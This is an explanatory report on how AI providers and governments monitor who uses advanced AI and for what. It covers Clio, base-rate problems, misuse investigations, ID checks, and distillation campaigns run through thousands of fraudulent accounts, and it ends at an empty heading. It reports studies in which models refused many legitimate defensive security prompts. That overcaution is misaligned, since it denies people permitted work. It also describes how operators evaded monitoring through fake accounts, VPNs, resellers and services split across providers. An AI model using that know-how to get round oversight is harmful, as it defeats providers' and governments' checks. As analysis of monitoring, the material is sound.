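# Can anyone reliably tell who is using advanced AI and for what?

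## What would it take to know who is using AI and for what?

Advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general-purpose models that write text and software, analyse data and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments, researchers and the companies that build them want to know who uses these systems and what for, because export bans, misuse investigations and estimates of AI's economic effects depend on this information.

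Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define ecosystem monitoring as the study of the real-world uses and impacts of AI systems. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study that looks for AI-written text in public documents, follows earlier work in describing this monitoring as an underdeveloped capacity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, calls thorough awareness of AI use "inherently hard" to maintain and warns that a determined adversary can get around most available methods.

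### Four separate facts

An observer would need to know which person or organisation is behind the use of AI, which model they are using, what they are using it for, and how much they use it. An observer can know one of these and still not know the others, or be wrong about them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which nobody had complete information. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot then showed Claude's answers to the customers, who knew their own purposes but believed they were using Kimi. Anthropic knew the model and could count the requests, but its account records identified the wrong users. Everything it learned about the real users came from the requests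 themselves. One user, for instance, loaded surveillance-camera data about a single person in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic judged that this user was likely affiliated with the Chinese military.

This is one company's account of a competitor. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter who say that China's internet regulator is investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer that Anthropic accused of the same practice. The investigation does not by itself establish what either company did.

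The amount of use affects how the other three facts should be interpreted. A single question about how malware hides itself probably comes from curiosity or coursework, but thousands of such questions in a night, each about a different company's servers, suggest that someone is planning an attack.

### How people reach a model, and who could be watching

Training gives a model its abilities, and running the trained model to produce an output is called inference. Nearly all everyday use of AI is inference, and where it happens largely determines who could observe it. It often happens on a server belonging to a provider, a company that runs a model and sells or gives away access to it. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without the developer's involvement.

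| Route to the model | Who stands on it | What they could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app or website | The provider; the user's internet company or employer | The provider: account, payment, device and conversation. The network: that a connection took place, when, and how much data passed |
| API, the interface through which software sends requests | The provider; the business that built the software | The provider: the business customer and its requests. The business: its own end users |
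| Intermediary, such as a cloud platform, gateway or reseller | The intermediary; in many arrangements the provider too | The intermediary: its customers, and often their requests. The provider: requests that may arrive with no end user's name |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | The cloud company | The customer's account, the payments, the hardware and the hours of use, but not normally the requests |
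| Open-weight model on the user's own machine (local inference) | No outside company | Nothing about the use itself; a download site or hardware seller may have a record of the earlier step |

Providers know less about who is using their models in the lower rows of the table. An API customer is typically a business whose own customers write the prompts. With a reseller, even the business may be fictitious. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which their makers do not allow in China. Such resellers take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. The reseller can then identify users better than the provider can, and Anthropic reports that operators of such services often secretly save users' exchanges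 and sell them.

Theft can also obscure who is using AI. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole API keys (the passwords that identify a paying customer's software) and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Such traffic reaches the provider under the victim's name.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines uses a cloud company instead of a model provider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts the access points for cloud computing and hardware as a significant source of visibility into who is using computing power, for what and where. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware doesn't need the cloud company either. Models run this way can still be capable, since the same document puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

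According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the main regulations and standards typically make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems responsible for monitoring, using whatever operational data they can access. Users, auditors, researchers and public incident databases add cases that those organisations miss. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there may be no organisation in a position to monitor its use.

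Two complications do not fit in the table. First, AI developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, and outsiders see very little of that use. Second, some AI systems are agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and sometimes delegating work to other agents. After one instruction from a person, an agent may generate hundreds of requests that no human wrote or read. "The user" could then reasonably mean the person, the company that built the agent, or the software that sent a given request, and anyone monitoring use needs to decide which of these to identify.

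### Why purpose is harder to know than activity

Usage records, where they exist, cover activity, which is what someone asks a model to do. An observer has to infer the purpose, or what the person wants the result for, and can get it wrong even after reading every word.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private Python codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious security flaws in web applications. A company's security engineer might send that request before a product launch to find the flaws and fix them. An intruder who has just stolen the code might send the same request to find a way in. Asking why they want the scan does not help much, because the intruder can claim to be the engineer. The paper therefore proposes that developers decide what to refuse largely on a request's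 technical content. This is a sensible way to decide what a model should answer, but adopting it means accepting that a request and its stated purpose do not reliably show what the user intends.

There is some evidence that inferring a user's purpose from a prompt can go badly wrong. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate defensive purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused more often when students said they had authorisation (21.8%) than when students did not say so (11.6%). When a prompt combined a claim of authorisation with words such as "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate reached 50%. Campbell and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that models learn to treat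 claims of authorisation as suspicious because attackers often make false ones. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but it is still difficult to tell defenders from attackers when both use the same words.

Human experts, too, can find that a request does not contain enough information to show whether it is benign or high-risk. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists helped reduce 300 candidate requests to 150, keeping a request only if all three agreed on its category. Fifty were benign, fifty were high-risk, and fifty were ambiguous, either because the capability had both good and bad uses or because details of the authorisation, target or setting were incomplete. The equal split was a design choice and does not indicate how common ambiguous requests are in real traffic.

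Sometimes a conversation doesn't contain enough information to show what the AI is being used for. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to play romantic partners, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators' instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", although Claude did recognize the harm in its reasoning in a few sampled cases. The apps were fraudulent because users were paying to keep talking and had no way to tell the AI personas from the real people mixed in among them. To establish the purpose, an investigator had to know about the app and the business as well as the text.

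### Three standards of knowledge

How much evidence is enough depends on what someone intends to do with it.

A population estimate measures something about a group, such as the share of companies that use AI or the share of last year's press releases that AI helped to write. It doesn't identify individual users, and a statistician can often correct for known errors. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* lists surveys, direct usage monitoring, trends in computing power, and its own method of detecting AI text across many documents. These signals are mostly useful for population estimates.

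A lead is a reason to look more closely at a particular account, document or customer. Leads can be useful even if most are wrong, provided that checking them takes little effort and nobody suffers in the meantime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains why they are often wrong: red-teamers, who probe a model for weaknesses in order to fix them, can look just like people who mean harm, and people who mean harm may spread their activity over several accounts so that no single one stands out.

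Proof about one user is evidence strong enough to justify closing an account, failing a student or bringing a charge, where a mistake would harm an identifiable person. Even investigators with full access to a provider's records tend to stop a little short of claiming such proof. Anthropic connected an espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, based on an operator's language and online handle, the choice of targets and the methods used. It described its attribution as "consistent with public reporting". That evidence may be ample for banning accounts and warning the victims, but a court would probably require more.

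### The base-rate problem

An alert is a lead rather than proof partly because, when the activity being sought is rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even if the false alarm rate is low. In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection, the automatic detection of break-ins on a computer network. Erbacher (2022) revisits it in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and complains that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

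Three quantities matter. The base rate, π, is the share of all cases that really are what the observer is looking for. The detection rate, s, is the share of those true cases that the method catches. The false positive rate, f, is, in the definition that *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives for intrusions, the probability that the method flags something innocent. What an investigator wants to know is the precision, meaning the share of flags that are correct:

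precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a provider has a million users and 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are planning a crime. A detector with s = 99% catches 99 of them. If f = 1%, it also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent users, or 9,999 people. The detector classifies 99% of users correctly, but only 99 of its 10,098 flags, about 1%, are right.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Precision |
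|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | about 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 99,000 | 9,000 | about 92% |

Raising s to 100% in the top row hardly helps, because it adds only one correct flag. Lowering the false positive rate, f, helps more, but as a rule of thumb it has to fall to roughly the base rate before half the flags are correct. The same detector does well in the bottom row because the thing it looks for is common there. A false positive rate is therefore of very little use for judging how far to trust a flag unless the base rate is also given.

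A second check can make a weak lead much stronger. If investigators run another test with the same error rates on the 10,098 flagged users, about 98 guilty and 100 innocent people remain, and precision rises from 1% to about 50%. This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Another classifier reading the same conversation will tend to flag the same innocent phrases, whereas a payment record or a victim's complaint is new evidence.

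Estimating how common a use of AI is across a population is easier, up to a point, than identifying individual cases. Suppose a detector flags a share q of all cases, including a known share s of true cases and a known share f of the rest. The true share is then π = (q − f) / (s − f). With s = 99% and f = 1%, a detector that flags 10.8% of documents implies that 10% are true cases, even though nobody can say for certain which ones. A small error in f barely changes this estimate. If f was really 1.1%, the true share is 9.9%.

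But when the true base rate is only 1 in 10,000, the same small mistake about f produces an estimate of about 11 in 10,000, which is 11 times too high. Most kinds of AI misuse also have no trusted figure to check such an estimate against. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic data on the prevalence of AI-related harms as limited for most risks.

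## What can the company that runs a model see?

A provider can observe more about the use of its models than anyone else, because it normally has to receive each request in readable form to answer it. Most of what it records is content: the user's prompts and files, the model's answers, and any system prompt (the standing instructions that a business adds to every conversation in its own product). The provider also has account details such as an email address, billing details for paying customers, and connection data, including the time of each request and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). For agents, it also receives tool calls, which instruct other software to search the web, run a command or open a file. If that software runs on the customer's own computer, the provider gets the instruction and whatever result comes back to the model, but it cannot observe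 anything else on the machine.

The content of conversations is the best evidence of what people are doing. Account, payment and connection data are more useful for identifying them, although false accounts make these data less reliable. There is far too much content for people to read. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), a summary of research on ChatGPT, reports more than 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. Providers therefore use AI models to read and label conversations.

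### How Anthropic's Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Claude models do most of the work, in four steps:

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted overall. It has to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names. Ordinary software adds simple features, such as the number of turns.
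2. Another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the summaries into k groups by putting each one with the nearest group centre.
3. Claude reads 50 summaries from inside each group and 50 of the most similar ones outside it. It then writes a short title and a description that distinguish the group from its neighbours.
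4. Claude proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each group to a category. It repeats this until thousands of small groups fit under a manageable number of headings.

Anthropic does not publish the value of k. Anyone who knew it could work out how large a coordinated campaign could grow before Clio showed it as a separate group.

Two further safeguards protect privacy. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude then removes any remaining description that contains private information, including details that could identify a small business or a village. To test these safeguards, Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. It was right on 98% of 1,237 separate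 test examples. The research version of Clio can therefore show what large groups of people use Claude for, but Anthropic designed it not to show who they are.

The main accuracy test used 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, whose topics the researchers knew in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness when it wrote those conversations. A weakness of the whole test is that Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations, and real ones are probably messier.

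In a smaller check on real data, human reviewers compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate, or 93% in the half that the researchers had picked at random. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics. These tests all measure whether Clio correctly identifies the subject of a conversation, not the user's purpose, which Tamkin and colleagues say it cannot identify definitively.

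Tamkin and colleagues then applied Clio to one million conversations from a week in October 2024 and found that more than 10% were about web and mobile app development. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, adds that education made up more than 7% and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. There were also thousands of smaller groups, including dream interpretation and crossword hints. The mix was different when the researchers ran Clio on two public collections of chatbot conversations. One contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and the other had more attempts to test what a model would agree to do. Figures from a single service are therefore a poor guide to how people use AI in general.

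### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

OpenAI's researchers and academic economists published a comparable study of ChatGPT in 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI says the analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations. The researchers used GPT-5, one of OpenAI's own models, to label messages by topic, by the user's goal, and by whether the message related to work. Work use grew over the period, but non-work use grew faster, rising from 53% of messages to more than 70%. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up only a small share.

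For the January 2026 edition of its recurring Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether each one was for personal, educational or work purposes. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) uses conversations sampled every day, whereas earlier editions used a single seven-day sample. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These patterns are good evidence that the labels reflect real differences in how people use Claude, because their timing was predictable.

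| | Clio, first large sample | ChatGPT study | Economic Index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, October 2024 | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, up to July 2025 | Continuous daily sampling, including April and May 2026 |
| Labelling | Claude summarises each conversation; software groups the summaries | GPT-5 assigns messages to set categories | Claude assigns conversations to set categories |
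| Main shares | App development over 10%, education over 7% | More than 70% of messages unrelated to work | Personal use about 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends |
| Left out | Business and API customers | Use outside the consumer product | API traffic that does not come directly to Anthropic |

The table shows twice the share of non-work use for ChatGPT as for Claude, partly because the services attract different people and partly because the companies categorise purposes differently. Anthropic has a separate category for coursework, whereas OpenAI's researchers only asked whether a message was work-related, so a student's essay presumably counts towards OpenAI's 70% non-work figure. The June index also covers some of Anthropic's business products, while the ChatGPT study covers no equivalent products.

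The June index also labels what Claude produced in each conversation, but the kind of output can reveal little about its purpose. When Claude wrote a plan or strategy, for example, 44% of the conversations were for work and 49% were personal. The plans included business strategies and workout schedules.

Inferring someone's job from their requests is even riskier. Anthropic linked usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 users. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers may have been more willing to answer the survey. Anthropic also suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than management. If so, anyone who guessed users' occupations from their conversations would miss many managers.

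### How providers find misuse

To stop misuse, a provider has to connect conversations to accounts, which the research version of Clio deliberately prevents. Anthropic therefore has a second version for safety work, without the minimum group sizes or the privacy audit. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that a small number of authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts.

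Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and openly available information as starting points for investigations. The detection tools include classifiers, models that score conversations for signs of prohibited use. Tamkin and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers by having Claude separately rate how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was. Across groups of similar conversations, the two methods broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, apparently because CVs contain so much personal information. They also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of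 unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

Investigators can spot some misuse only by comparing accounts. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. OpenAI (2025) likewise describes its method as looking for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

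A similarity between accounts is still only a lead. In a separate investigation, OpenAI found that an account on the social network X had posted images that a known Chinese influence operation had also shared, but judged that this was not enough to establish a connection. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on Clio's groupings alone; designated staff read the flagged conversations first. Clio is also little help in finding a single extreme case, because it only finds patterns shared by many conversations.

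### Influence campaigns and hacking

A provider's records can occasionally reveal far more than what users publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026, describes one influence campaign from Russia and another from Iran. The Russian group targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and was linked to a supposed research institute called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. They used VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

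According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly saw the operators writing internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases did not see them creating campaign material. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, explains that the reports discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions. From this, OpenAI inferred that the group probably controlled the institute rather than just working for it or observing it. The institute's own staff in Latin America apparently did not know this. They had written much of its published research themselves, so someone searching its website for AI-written text would probably have found little. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the internal reports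 also provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

People reporting their own success to their bosses have a reason to exaggerate, so outside confirmation matters. OpenAI cited fact-checks and official denials, including one from the Bolivian government after someone faked an audio clip saying the government was about to shut off La Paz's water supply. OpenAI rated the campaign 5 out of 6 for impact, while most campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2. It did not name the organisation responsible. The best clue was that the operators had asked about Politology, a reported successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation.

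In the Iranian case, seven fake journalists placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles, prepare pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments. OpenAI thought they resembled a commercial company running a campaign for hire, but did not identify the company or any client. According to Antoniuk, the earliest article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the campaign had been placing articles for more than a year when OpenAI made it public.

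Anthropic's September 2026 report, which described the Moonshot case, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) gives more detail on the case that Anthropic connected to Midnight Blizzard. The hackers targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. They broke into companies that provide hotel Wi-Fi and altered DNS records, which tell a computer where to find a website, to send travellers to servers the hackers controlled. Anthropic also cited a Microsoft investigation, whose evidence did not come from Claude conversations, and published technical traces of several attacks, which other security teams can look for on their own networks. Outsiders can therefore check parts of Anthropic's account, even though they cannot read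 the conversations behind it.

### Why these reports do not measure misuse

Martin points out that Anthropic's report contains no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects. Such figures would be useful, but they would count only what the company caught. Suppose a provider stops 50 operations in a year. The total was 100 if it catches half of all operations, and 1,000 if it catches one in twenty. If the count rose to 80 the next year, the cause could be more misuse or better detection.

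A provider could estimate what it misses by having staff read a random sample of conversations, but this works badly for rare behaviour. If reviewers read n conversations and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean conversations, that limit is about 1 in 1,000, so a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have almost 100,000 harmful ones.

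Comparing two independent ways of finding misuse is more economical. Suppose that classifiers find 60 operations, outside tips lead to 40, and 12 operations are on both lists. The classifiers caught 12 of the 40 operations in the tips, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all operations, then their 60 finds imply a total of about 200:

estimated total = (found by classifiers × found through tips) / found by both = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

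Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. It assumes that being on one list does not make an operation more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for misuse, because careless operators are easier to find by any method, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Skilled operators who appear on neither list hardly affect the calculation. Tamkin and colleagues accept a similar limit for Clio, which they say cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

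### What the provider cannot see

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after responding. Anthropic leaves these customers out of its Clio research, and Tamkin and colleagues say it also excludes certain trusted organisations with such agreements from its safety investigations. A provider can still run a classifier while it handles a request, and it must still measure usage for billing. But it cannot later compare thousands of conversations, the method Anthropic used to find the spam network.

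A provider sees even less when a customer runs the model on its own systems. A company might do this to protect trade secrets, and a military or intelligence agency might run a commercial model on an offline classified network. The provider may have negotiated rules for the model's use, but if no records leave the network, it has to rely on the customer to report whether users follow them. A provider's public figures on use, however detailed, may therefore omit some of the uses that matter most to governments and the public. They may also omit such uses when requests pass through an intermediary.

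Encryption can hide content from the provider even when the model runs on the provider's own servers. In confidential computing, a request stays encrypted until it reaches a protected area of the processor, which the provider's staff cannot look into. The hardware also issues a signed statement of which software is running, so the customer can check that nothing is copying the data. With homomorphic encryption, the computer processes the data without ever decrypting them, but this is so much slower that it is hard to use with large models. In both cases the provider can still see which account is using the model and how much. It could also put a misuse classifier inside the protected area and allow only alerts to leave. Investigators would then have no conversation to check an alert against, which is a serious drawback when many alerts are false.

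Finally, each provider has records only of its own service. People can divide a task between several services so that no single company sees enough to recognise what they are doing. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that tried to use other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. In another Russian case, the operators ran a website that claimed to represent a community of international experts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online; OpenAI's models had not generated the site's content. OpenAI could piece these operations together because the videos and articles were public. If someone used three different models to write three parts of a piece of malware, each provider might have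 only a harmless-looking fragment and no published material to compare it to.

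## Can that company tell who its users are?

A provider's records describe what an account did, but they don't reliably show who used it. One person can open fifty accounts, an office can share one, and a thief can use somebody else's. To identify its users, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together and then who is using them. Providers are usually much better at grouping accounts than at naming the people behind them.

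### Clues that come with an account

A payment card normally comes with a name and a billing country, but free accounts have no card. An IP address suggests where the user is, unless they use a VPN. The language someone writes in, the hours they are active and the prompts they reuse are also clues. Even false details can be useful. If two hundred accounts share one card and send near-identical requests in turn, one operator probably controls them all, even if the name on the card is false.

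A phone number gives the company a little more evidence of who a user is, but that evidence is weak. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people no longer need a number to open a ChatGPT account, but developers must confirm one before creating their first API key. This slows down anyone who wants hundreds of keys.

Providers can also estimate a user's age without learning their name. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and should have the extra protections of ChatGPT for Teens. Eligible users can verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. If 10% of accounts belonged to under-18s, and the system caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would flag 90 teenagers and 45 adults out of every 1,000 accounts. A third of the flagged users would be adults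 who have to choose between a restricted service and proving their age.

Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use its consumer product. Its *Age assurance on Claude* says that new users must confirm they are adults, and that the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. The user can get the account back by passing an age check run by Yoti, another outside company, with a selfie, an ID document or Yoti's own app. Yoti then deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* adds that app stores in certain US states must also share users' age information with developers, and that Claude's mobile app uses this information to block minors.

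### Who has to show identification

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced ID checks for some developers, called Verified Organization. Singh, in Business Standard, reported that developers would need a government ID to unlock OpenAI's most advanced models, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as of August 2026 the company may require a business check, an identity check or both before granting access to certain products, features, models or programs. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name, its address and information about its activities or intended use, which OpenAI may compare with official records. For the identity check, someone photographs a physical government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

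Anthropic announced identity checks in 2026, and its privacy policy has covered them since 8 July. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said the change affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a broader policy, under which Anthropic may ask users for ID when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Under either description, most people can use Claude without showing ID. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July changes to the Free, Pro and Max plans. Business and API customers have separate agreements.

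| Service | Who faces a check | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT account | Anyone opening one | No phone number |
| ChatGPT age check | Users who want to verify their age, where available | Evidence of age, through Persona |
| OpenAI API, first key | Developers | A phone number |
| Certain OpenAI products, models and programs | Organisations or individuals seeking access | Business records, a government ID with a possible selfie, or both |
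| Claude age check | Users who show signs of being under 18 | A selfie, an ID or Yoti's app |
| Claude identity check | Some consumer users, in the circumstances Anthropic lists | A physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie |

*Rules as the two companies described them between June and August 2026.*

The selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport, because the face has to match the photo. But the check only matches a face to a document at the moment it takes place, so it cannot show who uses the account the next day.

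In June 2026, the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

### 24,000 accounts and three laboratories

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

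The pattern of requests revealed the campaigns, rather than any single request. Anthropic published an approximate example of a prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete reasoning. Any office worker might write that, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability. Some DeepSeek prompts were more unusual, asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished and write it out step by step. This produces training material for a model that is learning to reason.

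Anthropic had to group the accounts before it could identify who ran them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic with coordinated timing, as if one workload were spread across them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the connection between them harder to spot. To identify the operators, Anthropic used IP addresses, the metadata attached to requests, and information about the servers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

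This is fairly strong evidence, because several kinds of clue support the same conclusion and an outsider would have struggled to fake them all. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in the attributions. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, but its public account describes the metadata without reproducing it, so most readers have to trust Anthropic on the last step of the attribution.

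Anthropic's sign-up checks did less well. Whatever information they required, they did not stop the 24,000 accounts from opening, and those accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic detected at least one campaign, MiniMax's, while it was still running. But it identified the labs from what they did after they had access, not from what they said about themselves when they signed up. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters had most often exploited.

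The tightening did not end the problem. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. It ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, after the February disclosure, and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day in total but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. The average would be higher if many of the accounts lasted only a few days. Even so, a per-account usage limit would have to be very strict to stop such a campaign, and it would annoy many ordinary customers.

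By September, Anthropic was accusing seven labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI had made a similar complaint to a US House committee in February, saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

### The US advisory and China's reply

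On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and said it was carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence that the state directed the distillation.

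Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they say R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, but not for the original R1. The mistake is a reason not to treat every detail in the advisory as established, though it does not undermine the evidence about accounts.

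China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that they had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide, and said that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also objected to the rules that the accounts had allegedly broken, calling broad geographic restrictions in user agreements unfair terms imposed by companies that abuse their market position. An earlier ministry statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), also made a flat denial and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

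The accused companies have said much less. Associated Press (2026) received no immediate response from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI. DeepSeek had previously addressed a different accusation from Anthropic's. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, it said it trained V3 on data collected from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI.

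The ministry reasonably points out that distillation is ordinary and that American companies wrote the rules in question, but whether those rules are fair has no bearing on who ran the accounts. On that question, the ministry offered only a general denial and did not explain the shared payments and matching staff profiles.

### Resellers and shared accounts

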